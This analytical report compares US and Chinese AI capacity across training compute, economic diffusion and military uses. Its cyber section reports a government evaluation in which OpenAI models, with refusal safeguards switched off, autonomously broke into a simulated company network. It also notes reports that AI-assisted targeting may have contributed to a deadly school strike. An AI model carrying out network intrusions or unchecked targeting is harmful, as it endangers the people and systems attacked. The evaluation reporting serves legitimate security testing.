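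V4 doesn't show that DeepSeek has since solved the problem. Huawei announced in April 2026 that its systems could run the model, but that concerns inference, not training. In February, a US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import. CAISI tested V4 on Nvidia chips, so its results don't measure how well the model runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.

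Two other companies report that they have trained large models on Chinese hardware:

- Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 domestic accelerators.
- China Telecom, a state-owned operator, says it trained Xing 4.1 on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs.

An outside evaluator can download an open-weight model and measure how good it is, but can't tell from the parameters which chips it was trained on. To confirm the hardware, the evaluator would need access to the data centre or its records. A company could also do most of a training run on Chinese chips but use Nvidia chips for the early experiments or to generate training data. The claims about LongCat 2.0 and Xing 4.1 are therefore based on the companies' own statements. Neither model was among the three that CAISI assessed between April and July 2026.

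Both claims are plausible in terms of computing power. China Telecom's cluster is rated at about 6,500 H100e. If it runs at 30% of that speed, it could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about three weeks, but a run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 would take 13 months. Meituan's cluster could do the larger run in about two months if each of its chips is as fast as a 910C. Chinese companies delivered about 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, so 50,000 chips would be only 3% of that total.

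Learning to train on Chinese chips matters more for China's independence than for its current lag. Those chips provided about a third of Chinese companies' compute at the end of 2025. If developers went from using none of them for training to using all of them as well as they use Nvidia's, their usable compute would rise by half. With 15-fold yearly growth, that would shorten the lag by less than two months. Learning to train on Chinese chips would matter far more if the US managed to stop smuggling and foreign rentals, because those chips might then be most of the compute developers could add.

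### What more compute would buy

American developers also credit better methods for most of their progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own models, says that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the figures behind the lag formula, efficiency accounts for two thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the AI evaluator METR who sees efficiency as a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

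A Chinese company could manage a training run of that size. 50,000 chips as fast as the 910C, running at 30% of their rated speed, would complete 10^26 operations in about 100 days. Moonshot, a start-up, had enough compute to train Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model at its release.

Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because developers find better algorithms by experiment. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a company has to test many ideas at several sizes before it risks a full training run. With more compute, American companies can find out sooner which ideas work.

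Chinese developers also say that a shortage of compute holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to research while his team used most of its supply to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

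These developers have an interest in asking for more chips, but DeepSeek's pricing also suggests a shortage. When it released V4 in April 2026, DeepSeek said that a lack of high-end compute limited how many users the Pro version could serve, and that the price should fall once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume. DeepSeek would have had little reason to turn customers away if it had idle chips.

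Chan blames the shortage on limited capital, especially for start-ups, as well as on export controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer than their American rivals.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American model capabilities that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. The forecast was right about compute, but China's models ended the year more than eight months behind by Epoch AI's index.

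The lag could become much longer if American developers kept their methods secret. Suppose China had a seventh of America's compute and its hardware grew just as fast, but its algorithmic efficiency grew fourfold a year while America's grew sixfold. China would start about 10 months behind and fall another two months behind each year. Chinese developers can stay within months of the frontier on far fewer chips as long as most of what Americans learn from their larger experiments reaches China quickly.

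## Could China win the economic race with fewer chips?

An economy gains from an AI model only when people use it, and using a model takes compute, as training does. With fewer chips, China could therefore miss out on much of the economic benefit of AI even if its models were as good as America's. How much it misses depends on whether companies run short of compute before they run out of good uses for it.

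### Compute or diffusion

Lennart Heim argued in a 2025 commentary for RAND that total compute matters most. He treats AI systems as virtual employees who do all their work through a computer. Each one takes up some inference capacity, so a country with ten times as much compute can employ ten times as many of them, in fields from drug discovery to logistics. He also compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with a single production line can still build a flagship product, just as DeepSeek can train a good model. But a rival with ten factories can make far more of it at a lower unit cost, try out new products and reinvest what it earns.

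In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) distinguishes a country's capacity to invent new technologies from its capacity for diffusion, which means spreading them through many kinds of work. He thinks diffusion matters more for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI, because they have so many uses.

Ding bases this on past industrial revolutions, which he covers in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced new industries, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools through American factories, which could draw on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs.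 It didn't, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through American industry. An interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) describes the AI contest as a "diffusion marathon" that will last decades.

Ding's theory supports the case for a country with fewer chips only if that country is good at diffusion, and Ding doubts that China is. In his 2024 essay, he cites China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. That December, in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he called China a fast follower in AI and dismissed as an illusion the idea that it was about to overtake the United States. Ding (2023) also told a Senate committee that his theory concerns long-term economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

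Heim and Ding can both be right, at different times. Spare chips don't help a company until it knows what to do with AI agents, but after that a shortage of chips can hold it back. In 2026 AI companies in both countries have been short of compute, so for now more chips would benefit either country.

The economic benefit probably doesn't grow in proportion to compute, though, because companies that are short of compute give up their least valuable uses first. If the benefit grew with the square root of compute, for example, a country with 11 times as much compute would get only 3.3 times the benefit.

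### How many AI agents each country could run

A rough calculation shows what Heim's argument means in practice. It assumes that:

- at the end of 2026, data centres in the United States have about 33 million H100e and those in China about 3 million, as estimated earlier;
- half of this compute is available for inference;
- one H100e can write 1,000 tokens per second, shared among all the agents it serves;
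- each agent writes 50 tokens per second without a break.

The number of agents a country can run at once is then:

agents = H100e × share used for inference × tokens per second per H100e ÷ tokens per second per agent

- United States: 33 million × 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 330 million
- China: 3 million × 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 30 million

The United States has about 160 million workers and China about 730 million. There would be about two AI agents for every American worker and one for every 24 Chinese workers.

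The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of several, since the number of tokens a chip can write depends on the model and the length of the text. One check is ByteDance's Doubao, which handles more than 180 trillion tokens a day, or 2.1 billion a second, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). At 1,000 tokens per second each, that would take 2.1 million H100e, more than the 1.5 million the example allows for all inference in China. The likely explanation is that most of Doubao's tokens are text the model reads, which takes much less time per token than writing.

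The ratio of 11 to 1 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how fast a chip or an agent runs, as long as both countries use similar models. China could narrow the gap with more efficient models. If its agents needed a third as much compute per token, it could run 90 million of them. Many of its chips are also better at generating tokens than their H100e ratings suggest. Chips rented abroad, about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, would add 10 million agents at the original rate if the US government lets Chinese companies keep using them. Some of the 330 million agents in the United States would also be working for foreign customers.

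### Who uses AI more?

China has more AI users than the United States, but a larger share of Americans may use AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a November 2025 Microsoft estimate that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. That is about 150 million people in China and 58 million in the United States.

Chinese figures are much higher. *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the country had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, which was 42.8% of the population and 2.4 times as many people as a year earlier. TechNode (2026) reported that the research firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI apps in May 2026. Microsoft's estimate therefore now looks too low, even allowing for the months in between.

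Most people in China use these apps only briefly. QuestMobile reports an average of 183 minutes a month, or about six minutes a day over three sessions. Doubao has 382 million monthly users and processes 180 trillion tokens a day, or about 470,000 per user. Three short chats a day can't account for that many tokens, so much of the traffic probably comes from companies' software and from agents.

Surveys of business use are hard to compare, even within one country. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, but 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* found that 78% of American firms reported some use in a survey of senior executives. Part of the difference comes from firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI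 Users* (2026) puts the rate at 37% for firms with at least 250 employees but below 20% for those with four or fewer, and most firms are small.

*China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, puts AI adoption among China's larger manufacturers above 30%. That is close to the American rate for large firms, but it may include older kinds of AI, such as cameras that inspect products for defects. These surveys don't show that either country is clearly ahead in business use.

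Chinese software developers have been quick to adopt open models, which is some evidence against Ding's pessimism. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that developers in both countries adopted new open models at similar rates just after release. Adoption then levelled off in the United States but kept growing in China. But developers are among the easiest groups to reach, and Ding's theory is about whole economies.

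The Chinese government is trying to speed up diffusion through its AI Plus programme, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. The government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by the end of the decade. Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve many other sectors, and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), the official Chinese term "general AI" refers to systems with broad abilities that serve goals such as higher manufacturing productivity.

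It is too early to say whether AI Plus is working, and its targets make it hard to judge. Goujon and colleagues call them vague, since the government could count a phone with an AI assistant towards them as easily as a redesigned factory. They also expect the chip shortage to hinder the plan, because agents that carry out long tasks need far more data-centre capacity than chatbots do. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, thinks rapid adoption under the plan could bring enormous growth but also more social unrest, which might lead Beijing to slow it down.

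### Spending and revenue

American companies are investing almost six times as much in AI infrastructure as Chinese ones. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, compared with around $800 billion in the United States. That is twice what Chinese companies spent in 2025. The credit rating agency Moody's has similar figures, according to Caixin Global (2026). Chinese companies also get less compute for their money, whether they buy Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

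Chinese AI companies are now constrained by money as well as chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but negative 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The free cash flow of five large American companies fell from $191 billion to $14 billion over the same periods, but they can borrow more easily. They raised a net $163 billion of debt in that half-year, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies depend on bank loans and selling shares, so a fall in the stock market could force them to cut back.

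The Chinese state provides about a quarter of direct investment in AI, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a summary of Rhodium Group's research. In chips and servers, state investors provide 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14%. Rhodium expects state investment to stay focused on chips, so this money may do little for the companies that develop models.

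The tenfold difference in revenue that Epoch AI found is even larger. The journalist 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives the breakdown, with each company's recent revenue converted to an annual rate:

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
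| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

Chinese AI companies' revenue is growing quickly from this low base. Z.ai's rose about twentyfold between January and August 2026. But 凤凰网 reports that Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was only 26% in the first half of the year, compared with about 65% at Anthropic.

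Revenue is a poor measure of what a country gains from AI, because it leaves out the benefit to users. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25, about 89 times as much, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Opus is a much stronger model, but on routine work that both do well, V4 Flash is just as useful and earns its developer almost nothing. A country could therefore earn a tenth as much revenue from AI as another and still get much more than a tenth of the benefit.

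Low prices explain more of the gap than reluctance to subscribe does. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them, slightly more than ChatGPT's 5%. But Chinese subscriptions start at about 55 to 79 yuan ($8 to $12), while ChatGPT Plus costs $20.

The table's figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover paid access to models, but both companies also profit from AI in other ways. Alibaba earned $7.1 billion from cloud and AI computing services in the second quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. ByteDance benefits through advertising. Its video model has made short online dramas so cheap to produce that studios released about 128,000 of them in the first quarter, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025. The studios then bought advertisements on ByteDance's video app to attract viewers.

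Even so, low revenue is a weakness for developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which have no other business to pay for research and chips. Chinese models' months-long lag behind American ones makes this worse. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that the best models matter less to consumers than to businesses, which can turn better answers into higher profits. If he is right, American companies will keep many of the highest-paying customers.

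### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese companies have spread their models abroad by giving away the weights. Users can adapt an open-weight model to their own needs, and nobody can later withdraw access to it. Chinese models had more than 2 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, or 41% of the total, while American ones had 1.6 billion, according to Goujon and colleagues. Downloads overstate use, since one developer may download a model many times, but there are also signs of business use. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by making cheap Chinese models the default for its engineers. In July, 6.1% of American businesses that spend on AI paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January, according to payment data cited by Fortune (2026).

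The same openness makes it hard to earn money from the models, because any company with suitable chips can sell access to them. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between competing hosts. Other companies began offering it within hours. By 15 September there were 26 of them, and eight charged less than Z.ai. Use of the model on OpenRouter grew by 17% over the period, but Z.ai's share fell from 88% to 22%, so the number of tokens it handled each day dropped by about 70%. DeepSeek has the same problem. 张 reports an estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches the company.

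These hosts don't pay for training, so they can charge little more than it costs to run the chips. Hosts outside China can also buy Nvidia's latest chips, while Z.ai has to use whatever chips it can get.

Foreign customers have other reasons to choose an American host. Many already buy cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and may not want to send company data to China. Airbnb told CNBC that it uses Chinese open-weight models only to a limited extent, and always through certified providers based in the United States. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies work with Chinese models but US patents almost never mention them, which suggests that companies are wary of being seen to use them.

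Open-weight models allow Chinese developers to reach far more users abroad than they have the chips to serve. But when an American company runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in Virginia, the cloud provider and Nvidia earn the revenue, and the higher productivity benefits the American economy. On Ding's theory, this helps the United States more than China. Chinese developers do benefit when outsiders improve their models, and the Chinese government hopes to influence technical standards, but customers can change models easily.

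Some developers now want a share of the hosts' revenue. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting companies with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot has reportedly asked the largest American cloud companies for up to 30% of what they earn from the model. Moonshot may struggle to enforce the licence. American copyright law generally protects only human work, so it might not cover parameters produced by automated training, and Moonshot can't easily check what other companies run. Z.ai has made more progress. Amazon began offering GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and will share the revenue with Z.ai.

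Foreign sales matter because few customers in China pay for AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that demand from abroad drives Chinese developers' growth and that text models earn little in China. But low prices don't attract everyone. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) points out that most people abroad use free versions and never see the difference in price.

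### Robots and factories

China's best chance of gaining more from AI than the United States is in manufacturing, which makes up a much larger share of its economy. If AI made factories 10% more productive, China would directly gain about 2.5% of GDP and the United States 1%. But the same improvement in the rest of the economy would add 7.5% in China and 9% in the United States. China could therefore lead in factories and still gain less overall if AI improved office work much faster in the United States.

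Chinese AI companies already focus more on physical industries than American ones do. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a RAND study of AI developers in both countries, published in August 2026. Chinese firms were more likely to work on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy, while American firms were more likely to work on software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity.

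A robot also depends less on data centres than an office agent does. It has to react within a fraction of a second, so it usually runs its control software on an onboard chip, which can be much less advanced than the chips in data centres. Training the software still takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it once for thousands of robots.

China can build robots cheaply because most of the parts come from companies close to one another. Goujon and colleagues report that Chinese firms make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Morgan Stanley estimates that Tesla's Optimus robot would cost $131,000 without Chinese parts, instead of $46,000. A company in Suzhou now makes harmonic reducers, precision gears for robot joints, that are reportedly as good as its American competitor's and 30% cheaper. China is also the largest market for industrial robots, and in 2024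 Chinese suppliers provided more than half of the new ones there for the first time.

But those installation figures are a poor measure of AI use, because most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Factories bought them long before language models existed. General-purpose robots aren't ready to take over much factory work yet. Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that the industry was approaching its "ChatGPT moment" but still needed breakthroughs in software. Those breakthroughs could come from the United States, which has far more compute for training, although China could probably put the resulting robots to work faster.

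The outcome therefore depends heavily on timing. If most of the benefit over the next few years comes from running very large numbers of office agents, the United States will gain more, since it can run about 11 times as many as China. China has a better chance if AI spreads over decades, as Ding expects, and much of its value comes from machines that make and move things. Chinese factories would have time to adopt AI, and Chinese chipmakers would have time to expand.

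China would also need foreign buyers for the goods, because its factories already make more than the country consumes and household spending is growing slowly. Goujon and colleagues consider access to foreign markets the main condition for China's success in physical AI. If the United States and its allies shut out Chinese robots and other connected devices on security grounds, as they have with much of Huawei's telecoms equipment, China's factories could have too few customers.

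## Does a lead in chips bring a lead in military power?

A shortage of chips limits how many AI agents a country can use in its offices, but many military uses of AI need little compute. A drone can run a small model on a cheap processor, and militaries will usually run short of drones, training images or trained crews before chips. A lead in chips matters most in cyber operations, because attacks consist entirely of software and a slightly better model can succeed where an older one fails.

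### How much compute military tasks need

A drone that recognises tanks has to run an image-recognition model on each frame of video. A small model performs around 30 billion operations per frame, so processing 30 frames a second takes 0.9 trillion operations per second. If the processor reaches a fifth of its rated speed, it needs a rating of about 4.5 trillion, which many phones exceed. A million such drones would together have about 2,300 H100e of computing power, less than 0.1% of the compute in China. SMIC can make suitable processors without EUV machines, and they don't need HBM. Good training images are harder to get, because the model has to recognise camouflaged vehicles at night, in smoke and from unusual angles.

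Searching satellite images takes more compute, but still not much. If an intelligence agency photographed all 9.6 million square kilometres of China at a resolution of half a metre and cut the images into squares of 640 by 640 pixels, it would have about 94 million squares. One H100, running the same small model at 30% of its rated speed, could check them all in about 80 minutes. A model a hundred times as large would need 100 H100s to finish in the same time. Taking the photographs would be much harder, because each satellite passes over a given place only at intervals and clouds block ordinary cameras.

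The table gives rough estimates for these and other uses.

| Use | Compute | Suitable chips | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets on a drone or missile | About 0.002 H100e each | Phone-class processors | Number of weapons, training images, jamming |
| Searching satellite images | One to a few hundred H100e | Older AI chips | Satellites, cloud, decoys |
| Reading intercepted messages and reports | Tens to thousands of H100e | Older AI chips with enough memory | Access to secret data, time to check the results |
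| Planning and simulated battles | Tens to thousands of H100e | Older AI chips and ordinary supercomputers | Realistic data about weapons and opponents |
| Cyber agents | About 4 H100e each | The best available, if there are many agents | Quality of the model |

Simulated battles can use a lot of compute, because a model may need millions of them to find a good strategy. But if the simulation gives an enemy radar a range of 200 kilometres when its real range is 300, more chips will only refine a plan based on that error. Armed forces get more realistic data from exercises and combat. The United States has fought several wars since 1990, while China last fought a major one in 1979.

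### What the Chinese military buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernisation as a move from mechanisation to "informatisation" (connecting its forces through data networks) and then to "intelligentisation". In this last stage, AI analyses the data from those networks so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA wants to use AI in weapons, command, logistics and "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it), according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

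The idea fits a PLA doctrine called system destruction warfare. The PLA would try to paralyse an opponent's forces, rather than wear them down unit by unit, by hitting their communications, sensors and command posts. AI would help find the weak points.

Procurement records provide the best public evidence of what the PLA wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They picked out the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read many of them by hand.

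The PLA asked for a wide range of products. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 320 kilometres. Others wanted software to make deepfakes, predict social unrest or test encryption. The Japanese government used one of the encryption methods until 2013, so software that tests it might help the PLA read old intercepted messages. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines or interfering with satellites, areas where the PLA thinks the United States is strong. The PLA also wants systems that advise commanders, partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. RAND (2026) describes similar interest in logistics, such as managing supplies.

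Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often three to six months, so the PLA seems to be trying out many ideas cheaply. CSET also examined 2,857 contracts from the same two years and found 1,560 different winners, so the PLA draws on a wide range of suppliers. But the requests leave out classified programmes, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell from them which products worked or entered service. An earlier CSET study found that Chinese experts themselves worried about poor military data, sensors and testing.

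The PLA has been quick to request Chinese open-weight models. In 2025, Reuters found a dozen requests naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of requests for DeepSeek within six months. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe requests to use DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis, propaganda and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui wanted it for a cyber range, a network where soldiers can rehearse attacks.

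Open-weight models suit armed forces, which can run them on an isolated network where the developer can't monitor their use. One PLA project in 2026 required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to work without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee, which published these records, did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The committees also reported, with "moderate confidence", that a PLA cyber-espionage unit had a channel to the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

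### Does the PLA need American chips?

PLA units have continued to seek Nvidia chips despite the export controls. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests made between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American AI hardware. In May 2025, for example, a research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using versions of DeepSeek and Qwen small enough to fit on one or two chips.

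*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, analyses more than 3,800 procurement records and traces 374 companies involved in the trade. Some suppliers hid Nvidia chips inside servers sold as Chinese. Costello concludes that the controls caused shortages but did not stop the PLA from buying the chips. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a blacklisted university with close PLA ties bought H200s as recently as October 2026.

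Nvidia considers the quantities too small to matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware. That is fair for training frontier models, but a unit that only runs a finished model needs far fewer. At the previous section's rate of 1,000 tokens per second, sixteen H100s could run about 320 agents continuously.

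Export controls are unlikely to keep such small orders from the PLA, because smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. As McFaul and Bresnick argue, the controls can affect the PLA more by slowing commercial developers, since it mostly relies on models that companies have already trained. Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also thinks the controls keep the Chinese military behind. But the best Chinese models lag by only three to nine months, which would make little difference to translation or paperwork.

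### Maven and the war with Iran

The US military has already used AI on a large scale in war. Its main targeting system, Maven, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. The current version, from the American software company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, suggests targets and helps officers choose a weapon for each. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that when an army corps used Maven in exercises, about 20 people could handle as much targeting as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

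The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The military would need at least 42 analysts working around the clock to spend an hour checking each target.

One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the strike.

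If the officials are right, better chips would not have saved the school, because a targeting system that works from an old map will make the same mistake on any processor, and make it sooner on a faster one. At Maven's pace, even a 1% error rate would put ten wrong targets on the list every day.

Faster targeting also uses up weapons faster. In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that a war over Taiwan would exhaust some American long-range missiles in less than a week. Once those missiles ran out, finding more targets would be of little use.

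### Cyber operations

The case that compute matters for military power is strongest in hacking. Hacking doesn't require missiles or ships, and an attacker with enough compute can run thousands of copies of a skilled AI agent, each trying many approaches until one works.

The most striking evidence so far comes from *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026. It describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier tests AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so the model had to discover its own way in.

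| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. The twelve successes in a row are also unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

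Several conditions made the attack easier, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such requests.
- The network had automatic defences but no security team watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no passwords.

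Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search through but fewer ways to break in. AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

Tests on real products suggest that strong targets can still resist AI models' attempts to find flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, "Elite".

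A single cyberattack needs few chips. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour, enough to rent roughly four H100s at an assumed $3 an hour each. If half the compute in each country were available and both had equally efficient models, the United States could run about 4.1 million such agents at once and China 375,000. China would probably run out of valuable networks to attack before it ran out of agents. But searching the world's software for unknown flaws could use far more compute, and the first side to find a flaw can either exploit it or repair its own systems.

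The quality of the model matters more than the number of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed on a network that GPT-6.2 Astra beat every time in November, though AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A four-month lag can therefore decide whether an attack works. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Length means how long a human expert would need. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks about two thirds as long, and one nine months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

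Open-weight models have been catching up in hacking, but AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether they will match the sudden jumps of the newest closed models. Kimi K3's poor results in July suggest that the largest jumps may take Chinese developers longer to copy.

An American lead in hacking would have to produce results within months to matter. An intruder who gets into a network can stay there after the rival's models catch up, and a defender can use those months to find and fix flaws. China also doesn't need a frontier model to be dangerous. Probasco and colleagues cite Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, Chinese campaigns that gave hackers access to American telecoms companies and critical infrastructure.

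### Horowitz's theory and China's factories

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the armed forces that adopt an invention well gain the most from it, even if others invented it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers during the First World War but mostly treated them as support for its battleships. The United States and Japan made carriers the centre of their fleets, with new tactics, training and careers for naval pilots, and by the Second World War both were ahead of Britain.

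Horowitz expects an innovation to spread slowly if each unit is expensive or if armed forces must reorganise to use it. A high price favours rich countries, while the need to reorganise often hurts established powers, whose officers have built careers on the old way of fighting. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz added that technology from commercial companies tends to spread quickly, which makes it harder for the first country to keep its lead.

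AI fits both halves of the theory. Training a frontier model costs so much that few countries can do it, but the PLA can download one for free. Using it well then depends mainly on organisation, and neither side has an obvious advantage. The PLA's short contracts let it test ideas quickly, but its officers have little combat experience and a strong tradition of central control. American forces have used Maven in a real war, but they buy new technology slowly. Frontier chips would matter more if the best models became so much better than the rest that a military using them badly could still beat one using older models well. This may be close to happening in hacking, but there is little sign of it on the battlefield.

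China's clearest military advantage in this contest is its manufacturing capacity. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's commercial drones, and factories in China supply many of the motors, batteries and magnets that other drone makers use. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, many with Chinese parts. Through its Drone Dominance programme, the Pentagon aims for hundreds of thousands by 2027. China also makes larger unmanned weapons. It showed underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder.

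The difference in shipbuilding is even larger. A US Navy intelligence slide that became public in 2023 put the capacity of China's shipyards at about 23 million tons, more than 200 times that of American yards. These yards mostly build merchant ships, but China could use some of their capacity to replace lost warships. Its navy has over 370 ships and submarines, compared with just under 300 for the United States, although American ships are larger on average and carry more missiles.

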